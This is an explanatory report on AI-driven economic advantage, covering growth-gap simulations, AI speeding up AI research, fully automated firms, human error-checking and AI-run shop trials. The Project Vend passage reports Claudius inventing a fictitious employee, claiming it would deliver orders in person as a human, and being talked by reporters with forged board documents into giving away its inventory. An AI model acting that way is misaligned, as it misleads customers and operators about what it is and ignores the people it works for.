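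The top left case shows how a lead can grow even though rivals copy quickly and AI does not improve itself. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20 percent a year on their own, but each also adds 30 percent of its size to the other every year. If they start out equal, both grow by a net 10 percent a year and double in about seven years. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. If each gap added only 10 percent to the other, both would shrink.

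When hardware is scarce, the leader spends its extra income on chips, which let it run more AI, learn more and earn still more to spend on chips. Suppose the technology gap would shrink by 15 percent a year on its own and the hardware gap by 20 percent, and that β is 0.5. The lead then grows if μ is above about 0.046, which in Sytsma's calibration means spending nearly 5 percent of GDP on AI hardware every year. If β is 0.1, the threshold rises to 12 percent of GDP. Nobody has measured β for AGI, so the threshold is very uncertain. Sytsma puts worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 at a few tenths of a percent of GDP. The $725 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 is roughly 2 percent of American output, though some of it will go abroad or to other uses.

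### What the simulations found

Because most of these numbers are unknown, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from wide ranges. The leader began with an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Each run covered 20 years. The table averages the results over the four lengths of the advantage and both speeds of capital.

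| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The gaps tend to close | 21% |
| The gaps tend to widen, but the leader's income is less than 100 times the follower's by year 20 | 28% |
| The gaps widen, and the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's | 51% |

The threshold of 100 is arbitrary but very high. If the two start out equal, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach it in 20 years. If the leader then spent 10 percent of its annual income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire annual output.

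By Sytsma's definition, 79 percent of the runs ended in a decisive economic advantage, but that definition includes modest leads. In the middle group, the leader was on average about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years.

The high total also depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for r₁. The technology gap could compound at up to 50 percent a year or shrink at up to 30 percent, with every value in between equally likely. The positive values, which make up five-eighths of that range, represent an intelligence explosion, and the gaps always widen in those runs. Most of the reported divergence therefore follows from the choice of range.

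The split by driver is more informative.

| What drove the leader's income to 100 times the follower's | Runs |
|---|---|
| A technology lead that feeds itself | 1,942 |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 |
| The development flywheel alone | 2 |

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs probably had a self-reinforcing technology lead, and 78 percent of those reached the threshold, typically after about ten years. Only about 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so reached it, and they took longer. The flywheel alone rarely reached the threshold because growing deployment soon ran into a hardware shortage. In this model, extreme dominance depends mostly on whether AI research speeds up further AI research.

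Sytsma derives the upper limit of 50 percent from an estimate that automated research could make software progress three to six times as fast. He takes a fourfold speed-up, then guesses that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that rivals never copy a quarter of the leader's gain. The result is an estimate of how quickly such a leader would pull away. Using it in the model as the rate at which the gap compounds, so that each widening speeds up the next, requires a stronger assumption.

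The length of the head start mattered less than one might expect. With fast capital, extending it from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs that reached the 100-fold threshold from 46 to 62 percent, but the share in which the gaps tended to close stayed near 20 percent. As in the small model, a longer head start made a growing lead larger but did not make a shrinking lead grow.

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table shows how often a medium-strength policy kept the leader below the 100-fold threshold and, when it didn't, how long it delayed the leader.

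| Policy | Technology lead feeds itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | prevented 6%, delayed by 0.9 years | prevented 68%, delayed by 4.9 years |
| Ecosystem containment | prevented 0.6%, almost no delay | prevented 15%, delayed by 0.8 years |

A stronger form of denial prevented 93 percent of the cases in which the technology lead did not feed itself, but only 12 percent of the cases in which it did. Acting before the leader was five times as rich raised the latter to about 25 percent. The results for leads without an intelligence explosion come from only about 80 runs, so they are less precise than they look.

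### What the model assumes

Sytsma's most important assumption is that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. A bloc can replace any worker with a fixed amount of AI, so jobs that only people can do never become a bottleneck. Near-term AGI doesn't meet this assumption, because it cannot install an electrical transformer or sit on a jury. If people still do a large share of the work, additional AI raises output by less, and the feedback through income weakens. Sytsma works out a version with imperfect substitution and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible, though the timing would change.

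The competitors are blocs of countries rather than companies, which matters even more for rents. Technology spreads faster between Anthropic and OpenAI, which share a pool of staff, suppliers and investors, than between two hostile blocs. But companies can be bought or go bankrupt, so a company's lead can become permanent in ways that a country's rarely does.

The model also assumes competitive markets, so it excludes monopoly profits. It measures a bloc's total income, which could go to chip owners, workers or shoppers as easily as to an AI developer.

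Finally, the model's rates stay constant for 20 years. A follower that is far behind has more to gain from copying, so it may try harder. Sytsma notes that if diffusion sped up as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a large but finite size. The 100-fold gaps are therefore better evidence of which feedbacks are dangerous than of how large a lead would become.

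### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Since the technology lead matters so much, the strength of the research feedback is worth measuring directly. Cunningham and colleagues, economists from several universities and from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it depends on three links.

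Better algorithms make AI more capable. Doubling their efficiency, which halves the computing needed to train a model of the same ability, adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. More capable AI adds to the research effort, which produces better algorithms, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that effort has to double every time efficiency doubles for progress to continue at the same pace.

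The loop can therefore sustain itself only if 4.5 extra points on the index double the research effort. With continuous compounding, that is about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point in a model's score actually raises researchers' productivity by at most about 9 percent. Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Studies had found no clear benefit in February 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is probably too high because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Even at 9 percent, doubling the efficiency of algorithms increases research effort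 by only about 50 percent, and any further increase has to come from more people and chips.

This result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates range from well below threefold a year to tenfold. At the tenfold rate, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself.

However, Anthropic says in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI has made its research significantly faster but that it does not yet believe AI has doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Even a doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point, below both thresholds.

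But an average since early 2025 can hide a recent rise. Anthropic's index tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude does. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "led" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least did large pieces under close direction, but it did not work entirely by itself in any area Anthropic measured.

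To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then analyzed how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each was, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Outsiders cannot yet check these ratings, which come from Anthropic's own product.

The index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. If the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the rest, so the true speedup may be higher. But a large jump in the index is still compatible with Anthropic's claim that research is not yet going twice as fast.

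Other tests show AI getting better at the research itself. In one benchmark, a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues also report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025.

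Limited computing power may slow the feedback loop in AI research. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing power for final training and the rest for experiments. If AI agents propose ten times as many experiments but the number of chips stays the same, most of them will have to wait. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that such friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive, because adding agents to a problem produces more and more repeated work. If that is right, owning chips will matter more than owning the best model, and the strength of a company's feedback loop will depend on how many chips it can pay for.

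Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* is more optimistic about the loop, estimating a roughly 50 percent chance that better software alone could sustain an acceleration, leaving aside deliberate attempts to slow it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the most extreme growth, in which capabilities head toward infinity by a fixed date, is harder to reach than recent economic models imply. Each trip around the loop takes time because a new model has to be built before it can help build the next. Such extreme growth is possible only if that time quickly approaches zero, though progress could still be faster than exponential without it.

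An acceleration might also help less with commercial work than with AI research. Computers can check at once whether a program runs faster, so AI can improve quickly at such tasks. Finding out whether a marketing plan worked or a client is satisfied takes much longer. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that AI will accelerate in easily checked tasks before it does so across the economy. A developer could then pull far ahead in writing efficient code while its lead in translation or design hardly changed.

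### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country with a lasting lead in AI might come to dominate the world economy just by growing faster. According to Sytsma, the researcher Tom Davidson has argued that this could amount to strategic dominance in practice, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has argued that it could happen even if the technology improved gradually. Sceptics expect imitation and capital flows to prevent such dominance, as happened with earlier technologies.

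Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and AGI lets it grow by 30 percent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 percent. It would produce half of world output after about five years and nine-tenths after about 14. But if the others also reach 30 percent growth after two years, the country's share would rise only from 25 to about 35 percent and stay there. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how long the others would take to copy the AI or buy access to it.

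A follower's delay matters more if growth speeds up. A country one year behind the leader on the same path has about 7 percent less output if output doubles every ten years, and half as much if it doubles every year. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* explains how growth could accelerate this way because research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. If the two effects are strong enough together, the leader's share of output can keep rising even though nothing stops others from following it. The follower can prevent this only if its delay shrinks as fast as the doubling time.

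The leader would also depend on others while it grew. American AI companies rely on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch equipment, and these suppliers can raise their prices or refuse to sell. Local opposition can slow growth too. Cunningham and colleagues note that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

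## What a firm gains and loses by running without people

A firm that uses an AGI has to decide how much of the work to leave to people. People are slow and expensive compared with software, but they catch mistakes, know things that nobody has written down, and can sign contracts. The decision affects rents because an AI-only firm's closest competitor will often be a firm that combines people and AI. If such competitors can nearly match the AI-only firm, they will hold its prices down; otherwise, the first good AI-only firms could undercut them in one industry after another.

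The BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting company's think tank, asks executives to imagine a new insurer with no employees, 50 percent lower premiums and claims settled in minutes. The institute doesn't know whether such firms are five years away or 15. The price cut looks too large. If an insurer pays out 70 cents of every premium dollar in claims, eliminating all its other costs would lower premiums by only 30 percent. To halve premiums, the insurer would also have to pay less in claims, for example by detecting more fraud.

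### The case for removing people

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, makes a much broader case in his essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He thinks people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and too little on the fact that a firm can copy it, because it is software.

A company that wants a brilliant engineer today may search for months to find one. Once an AI system has that engineer's skill, the company can run thousands of copies for the price of the computing. It can also afford to train the system more deeply than it could train any person, because the copies share the cost. Specialist training that costs $10 million comes to $100 a copy if the system runs as 100,000 copies. A company could also copy a whole team that works well together and give each copy of the team a different project.

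Patel expects management to change the most. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, cannot follow the work of about 200,000 employees, so he depends on some 30,000 middle managers and their summaries. An AI chief executive could run as many copies of itself as the company had chips for. The copies could review every product, answer every customer, and share what they learned through a central system. If one good decision at the top was worth billions of dollars, it would make sense to spend billions on computing to reach it.

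An AI-only firm could also copy itself into another industry, and investors could put more money into the copies that did best. A successful company today can't make a second company just like itself because it can't duplicate its staff and habits.

Patel also uses the economist Ronald Coase's theory of why firms exist. Buying from outsiders involves transaction costs, such as finding a supplier, negotiating and checking that the work is done. A firm grows until arranging one more job internally costs as much as buying it. If copies of one AI can coordinate very cheaply, firms should become much larger.

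Supporters of this view add that an AI-only firm could deal with outsiders more cheaply, because it could compare thousands of offers and close a deal within seconds. It would learn the price of each deal, what the buyer asked for and which offers they turned down. A firm that made more deals would learn more and could make better offers next time, much as fast traders profit from seeing orders before others do.

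Most of these advantages don't require a firm to remove its people. A firm that uses both people and AI can also run a thousand copies of a good engineer or let an AI negotiate with suppliers. It falls behind only where work has to wait for a person, or where a person can't absorb everything the AI systems have learned. Patel's essay makes a stronger case for using a lot of AI than for using only AI.

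Copying also has a drawback that the essay mostly leaves out. If a bank's loan officers are all copies of one model, and that model misjudges a certain kind of borrower, the bank loses money on all its loans to those borrowers instead of only the loans one officer made.

Patel is only "25% sure" that his description is roughly right. He expects large AI firms to need competition, because internal plans can drift from what customers want unless profits and losses correct them. He also expects the conflict between managers and owners to worsen. Copies of one AI might not work against each other, but shareholders would know almost nothing compared with the AI that ran their company, so they would struggle to tell whether it was serving them.

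### What people still contribute

Some work stays with people because AI can't yet do it well enough, and some because law or custom reserves it for them.

| What people provide | What stands in the way of AI | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Ability: models miss many of their own mistakes | More reliable models, or automatic tests of the result |
| Legal responsibility | Law: an AI system cannot be sued | New laws, or owners and insurers who accept the liability |
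| Bank accounts and licences | Law: banks and regulators want a named person | A human owner who signs, or licences for AI systems |
| Customers' trust | Mostly custom | A good record, money-back guarantees, lower prices |
| Physical work | Ability: robots are still limited | Better robots, or hired people in the meantime |
| Private knowledge | Access: much of it is only in people's heads | Recording how people work, or learning on the job |

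The legal obstacles to an AI-only firm are smaller than they seem, because people can still own it. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires every corporate director to be human, and Britain requires at least one human director. Banks generally have to find out which people own or control a company before opening an account for it. One owner who signs the papers and otherwise leaves the AI alone can meet all of these requirements. If that person costs $100,000 a year and the firm does a million jobs a year, that comes to 10 cents per job. An AI system acting on its own behalf has no such owner, so the same rules could keep it out of business altogether.

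Licensed professions are harder to automate. If an engineer is liable for every design they approve, they will want to read each one. If that takes an hour and the engineer's time costs $80 an hour, it adds $80 to every job, however cheap the AI becomes. Only a change in the law, or an insurer willing to take over the liability, would remove that cost.

Trust could change faster, at least where customers mainly want good work. An AI-only translation service could earn trust by offering refunds and publishing its error rate. Some customers will still prefer a human therapist or waiter even if the AI is just as good, and better technology may never change that.

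Private knowledge gives existing firms an advantage, but it doesn't always protect their workers. An experienced employee may know which client pays late or why somebody altered a machine ten years ago. Once the firm records this, its AI systems can use it without the employee, while a new competitor still has no access to it. Patel expects private data to become a firm's main protection from competitors when anyone can copy skilled labour. He notes that General Motors could hire or copy Tesla's engineers but couldn't get Tesla's self-driving software and driving data without stealing them.

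### A job with fifty steps

Catching errors is the easiest of these contributions to price. Suppose a job has 50 steps, an AI gets each one right 99 percent of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 61 percent. A person who catches and fixes 80 percent of the errors cuts the error rate per step from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, which raises the chance of success to about 90 percent. In general,

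chance of success = (1 − error rate × share of errors missed) ^ number of steps

value of the person = gain in the chance of success × (value of the job + cost of a failure)

If a successful job earns $200 and a failed one earns nothing, the 30-point gain is worth $60. At $30 an hour, $60 pays for two hours of checking, or about two and a half minutes per step. A checker who needs five minutes per step would cost $125, so the firm would do better to accept the failures.

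The next table shows how the answer changes with the AI's reliability.

| Reliability per step | Success without a person | Success with a person | Most the firm should pay for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 36% | $72 |
| 95% | 8% | 61% | $106 |
| 99% | 61% | 90% | $60 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 99% | $8 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 99.9% | $0.80 |

As AI becomes more reliable, a person who checks its work at first becomes more valuable. At 90 percent reliability, the AI makes so many errors that the job usually fails even with a careful checker. The checker's value peaks at about 96 percent reliability and then falls quickly.

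A human checker can stay worth paying for as AI improves, either because failure is expensive or because customers may give better AI longer jobs. If a failed job also does $2,000 of damage, checking is worth about $85 at 99.9 percent reliability instead of $8. A 500-step job at 99.9 percent reliability per step again has about a 61 percent chance of success without a checker and 90 percent with one. If that job is worth ten times as much, the firm can pay ten times as much for checking.

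The firm might also deal with errors more cheaply by having the AI try again whenever an automatic test immediately shows that a job has failed. With up to three independent attempts, each with a 61 percent chance of success, the AI has a 94 percent chance of succeeding, which is better than the person's. At $10 an attempt, this costs about $16 on average. Retrying works for writing a program that has to pass a test, but usually not for translating a document for a client who can't read the original language.

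A second AI could do the checking. If it also caught 80 percent of the errors, a person who then caught 80 percent of the rest would add only 7.5 points, worth $15. But the remaining errors would probably be harder to catch, and a checker based on the same model may miss the same errors the model makes. In the freelance tests described earlier, an AI judge accepted nearly three times as much of one model's work as human evaluators did.

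### Bottleneck and supplementary work

The checking example covers a single job. Restrepo asks which work people would keep in a whole economy once AI could do everything and computing power kept growing. Whether people keep a type of work depends on whether the economy can grow without more of it.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow indefinitely unless more of that work is done or it becomes ever more valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food, delivering goods, making decisions and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing even if the amount of that work stays fixed and its price doesn't soar. He suggests that examples include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges, and perhaps academic economics.

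AI ends up doing the bottleneck work because adding computing power elsewhere stops raising output. Suppose every new power station in a country needs one design and one safety inspection. AI produces the designs, and 1,000 human inspectors can each approve one station a year. However much computing power goes into designs, the country can build only 1,000 stations a year. Extra designs are then worth nothing, so it makes sense to move computing power into inspections, even if an AI inspection uses 100 times as much as an AI design. Once AI does both, the number of stations can grow with the supply of computing power.

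This seems to conflict with the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which people should specialise in whatever AI is relatively worst at. Restrepo replies that, of the two trading partners, AI keeps growing while the human workforce stays the same size. In Ricardo's theory, a large enough country makes both goods because its small partner can't supply all it needs.

People can keep doing bottleneck work in this model. The 1,000 inspectors could keep their jobs and add 1,000 inspections to those done by AI, but if an AI inspection costs $40 of computing, nobody will pay a person more than $40 for one. A firm that employs people at that rate has neither higher costs than an AI-only firm nor any advantage over it. Restrepo finds that total wages would still be higher than before AGI, as long as labour and computing are the only scarce resources, but would shrink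 toward zero as a share of all income.

The model describes a distant limit, and near-term AGI falls well short of it. Restrepo counts robots and energy as part of computing power, and he assumes that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch. A near-term AGI can't repair a turbine, however much computing it has. The result also fails where the law requires a person. If only human inspectors may approve power stations, no amount of computing will produce a valid inspection, and the number of inspectors will still limit construction.

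The supply of computing also matters, because AI-only firms would be more likely to appear suddenly if it were plentiful. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so all the computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If an AGI needed as much computing as a brain, firms could replace very few workers at first and would start where it saved the most money. Byrnes's guess of under 10 cents an hour implies that AGI would need far less. Both numbers are very rough, but they lead to different transitions. Restrepo finds that wages change gradually when computing is scarce. When it is plentiful, AI takes over a task as soon as it is able to, and the pay for that task can fall suddenly.

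### How human firms using AI have fared

Software companies have gone furthest in giving work to AI, and human review is already a bottleneck for them. Programmers submit their changes as pull requests, which colleagues traditionally read before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company paid for as much AI as the developers wanted.

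By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. He and colleagues found a smaller increase when they compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. By that measure, output rose to 1.46 times its level before adoption. Other methods put the average gain after adoption at about 14 to 42 percent, so it is clearer that output rose than by how much. Developers gained about 12 percent when they first used AI, and more as they kept using it.

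The average gain was 44 percent in parts of the software created since 2022, but only 12 percent in older parts, which was small enough to be due to chance. This fits the idea that private knowledge makes people harder to replace, since old programs often contain decisions that nobody wrote down. But the newer parts also used more modern technology, which could explain the difference.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also commented less and often approved changes without commenting at all.

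The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is some of the best evidence that a firm can remove people from part of its checking without immediate harm. But the measure misses unnoticed faults and software that slowly becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues regard the company's productivity gains as an upper bound for the industry, because conditions there were unusually favourable.

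Human review has held up better elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 public code collections from AI developers and other organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. AI code can take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds for code written by AI.

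The AI was still cheap compared with a programmer. Spending on the main tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month, or about $19 per pull request. If a developer costs $15,000 a month and produces 1.46 times as much with $856 of AI, the cost per pull request falls by about 28 percent. If the work is equally valuable, an AI-only newcomer has to beat a price up to 28 percent lower than before.

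AI tools can increase the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they finish. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 percent, but releases of finished software by only 30 percent.

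Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and people's effort stays the same, then

growth factor at the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)] ^ (1 ÷ ρ)

Here θ measures how much a stage depends on the output of the previous stage, and ρ reflects how easily more of that output can replace human effort. Fitting the model to the oldest tools, which only help to write code, gives θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3. The negative ρ means extra code is a poor substitute for effort at later stages. Even if A is infinite, the next stage grows by a factor of only 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Applying the formula repeatedly gives the last column of the table.

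| Stage | Estimated effect of all AI tools | Model's prediction if AI wrote unlimited code and did nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | unlimited |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 1.59 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 1.32 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 1.20 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 1.14 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 1.09 times |

Unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9 percent. Today's tools do better because the newer ones also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The 9 percent estimate is too low for a real firm, since programmers who no longer had to write code could review and test instead. It still suggests that a company gains more from AI that adequately does the last stage people still do than from AI that does the earlier stages even faster.

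Most firms do not yet report that AI has affected their profits, the most direct measure of success. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting company McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that only 37 percent of respondents saw any effect on their company's operating profit. Yet 40 percent of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent.

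IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations in May and June 2026. No more than 12 percent of respondents were expanding their use of agents in any one department, so most firms may have used too few to change profits. Competition could also explain the result. If AI cuts costs by 10 percent for every firm in an industry and they all lower their prices to match, profits don't rise even though AI has worked. The survey therefore doesn't show that human firms are using AI badly, or that AI-only firms would easily earn higher profits.

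### Could incumbents clone every newcomer?

An AI-only newcomer that found a profitable product would have to keep others from copying it. Some people expect large companies to copy such products almost automatically. Google could have AI systems watch for new software that makes money, build a version of it, and offer that version to Google's existing customers. Today, copying every promising start-up would take too much of its staff's time and attention, but that obstacle disappears when programming is nearly free.

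Suppose a newcomer's app earns $1 million a month until a large company copies it. The newcomer earns $12 million if copying the app takes a year, but only about $230,000 if it takes a week. The smaller amount may not cover the cost of finding out what customers wanted.

App stores provide some evidence that building a product is already easier than finding customers for it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79 to 86 percent. Many of the new apps may be poor, or customers may not have found the good ones. Either way, a company that already has customers has an advantage that cheap programming can't provide.

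A large company may be too slow or bureaucratic to copy everything a newcomer does. It also can't easily copy the newcomer's private data, and some customers will stay with a newcomer that serves them well. But copying favours firms with complementary assets, whether or not they employ people, so an established firm could lay off most of its staff and still keep an AI-only newcomer out.

### When a person is worth the wait

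The cost gap between an AI-only firm and a human-plus-AI firm could become very small. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) describes Swan AI, an Israeli start-up that sells AI sales agents. In 2025, its three founders announced that they aimed to reach $30 million in annual revenue by using more than 20 AI agents instead of hiring anyone else. This plan is weak evidence of what works. But if three people ran a firm with that revenue and each cost $300,000 a year, replacing them would save only 3 percent of revenue. One bad decision could easily cost more than that, and early AI-run shops lost money.

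The stronger reason to remove the last people is that they slow the firm down. A trader who takes a minute to approve each order will miss any opportunity that lasts a second, while a company choosing where to build a factory loses almost nothing by waiting a day. Bohnsack and de Wet expect AI-led firms to compete at speeds that people can't follow, a situation they call synthetic competition. They still expect owners to set goals and limits, much as a passenger chooses a self-driving car's destination.

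People can therefore supervise without approving every job. In the study of 51 AI projects mentioned earlier, projects where AI agents passed only difficult cases to people had more than twice the median productivity gain of projects where people had to approve the work. Firms probably supervise riskier tasks more closely, so some of that difference may come from the tasks themselves.

A firm can also inspect a sample of finished work. If a model makes the same mistake in 5 percent of 10,000 jobs, a person who checks 100 of them at random has a better than 99 percent chance of finding it, and no job has to wait for review. Sampling works well for catching the repeated errors that come from running many copies of one AI. It would probably miss an error that ruins a single job, so a firm that designs bridges would still want a person to check every design.

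## AI-run businesses tested with real money

Since 2025, several companies have let AI models run small businesses with real money. None of the models was an AGI, and most of the businesses lost money. The trials are still useful because some of the failures came from the models' limits, while others came from problems that would have hurt any newcomer.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, set up most of the shops. An AI-run shop makes a profit only if its sales cover the costs of stock, rent, wages and the model's computing. Published results often leave out one of these costs, so the profits and losses reported in different trials may not be comparable.

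### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It could also search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesalers, without telling the model.

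Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for dangerous items, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free. Employees talked it into discounts, and it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, an office craze, and priced them below cost.

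It also invented an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and the next day it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer, as if it were human. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius now had a customer database, a browser for comparing suppliers and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic.

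The model, the tools and the instructions all changed, and the employees who were the customers grew tired of pressing for discounts, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the better model.

Anthropic also put Claudius under an AI chief executive based on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which both forfeit the full price of a sale. The chief executive approved about eight times as many of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently as it denied, and it denied more than 100. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite the chief executive, which had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius. A third agent, which only designed and sold merchandise, was more successful.

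The sums were small. In one message, the chief executive gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, of which the business had earned $2,649.20 so far. It also required a margin of at least 50 percent. Meeting both targets would have left at least $7,500 a quarter for labour and computing, and Anthropic does not mention the cost of the computing.

The agents knew too little about the law and remained easy to fool. They were ready to lock in a price for onions to be delivered in January until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. To stop thefts, Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, the reporters persuaded it to give away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One reporter used forged board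 documents that suspended the chief executive's powers.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco on April 1, 2026. Luna controlled the bank account, purchasing, prices and staff schedules. It chose to sell books, candles, games and other gifts, and held about 20 job interviews before hiring people to serve customers. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first, according to SFist (2026), and on the much stronger Claude Fable 5 by July, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

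Andon Labs still did a good deal itself. According to Moneywise, it signed the lease, legally employs the staff, and approves significant purchases. Luna claims in Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business* that it makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input, but an agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence.

Reports of the shop's finances conflict. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays the New York Times, reports that Luna had lost $62,000 after about four months. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), which relays two German outlets, reports that just over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left after about five months, a loss of nearly $40,000. Someone may have confused the money spent with the money left. Or the larger loss may include computing costs, since etailment also reports that Andon Labs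 has to pay Anthropic about $20,000 for running Luna.

A rough monthly budget helps show which loss is more plausible. Sales came to about $20,000 in five months, and rent is $7,500 a month. The table assumes that stock costs half its sale price and that one employee, paid $20 an hour, covers the shop's advertised 56 hours a week.

| Item | Per month |
|---|---|
| Sales | $4,000 |
| Stock | −$2,000 |
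| Rent | −$7,500 |
| Wages | −$4,900 |
| Computing | −$4,000 |
| Result | −$14,400 |

Four months at this rate would cost about $58,000, close to the $62,000 figure, before any spending on decoration or unsold stock. A $40,000 loss over five months is plausible only if Andon Labs paid separately for computing and some other costs.

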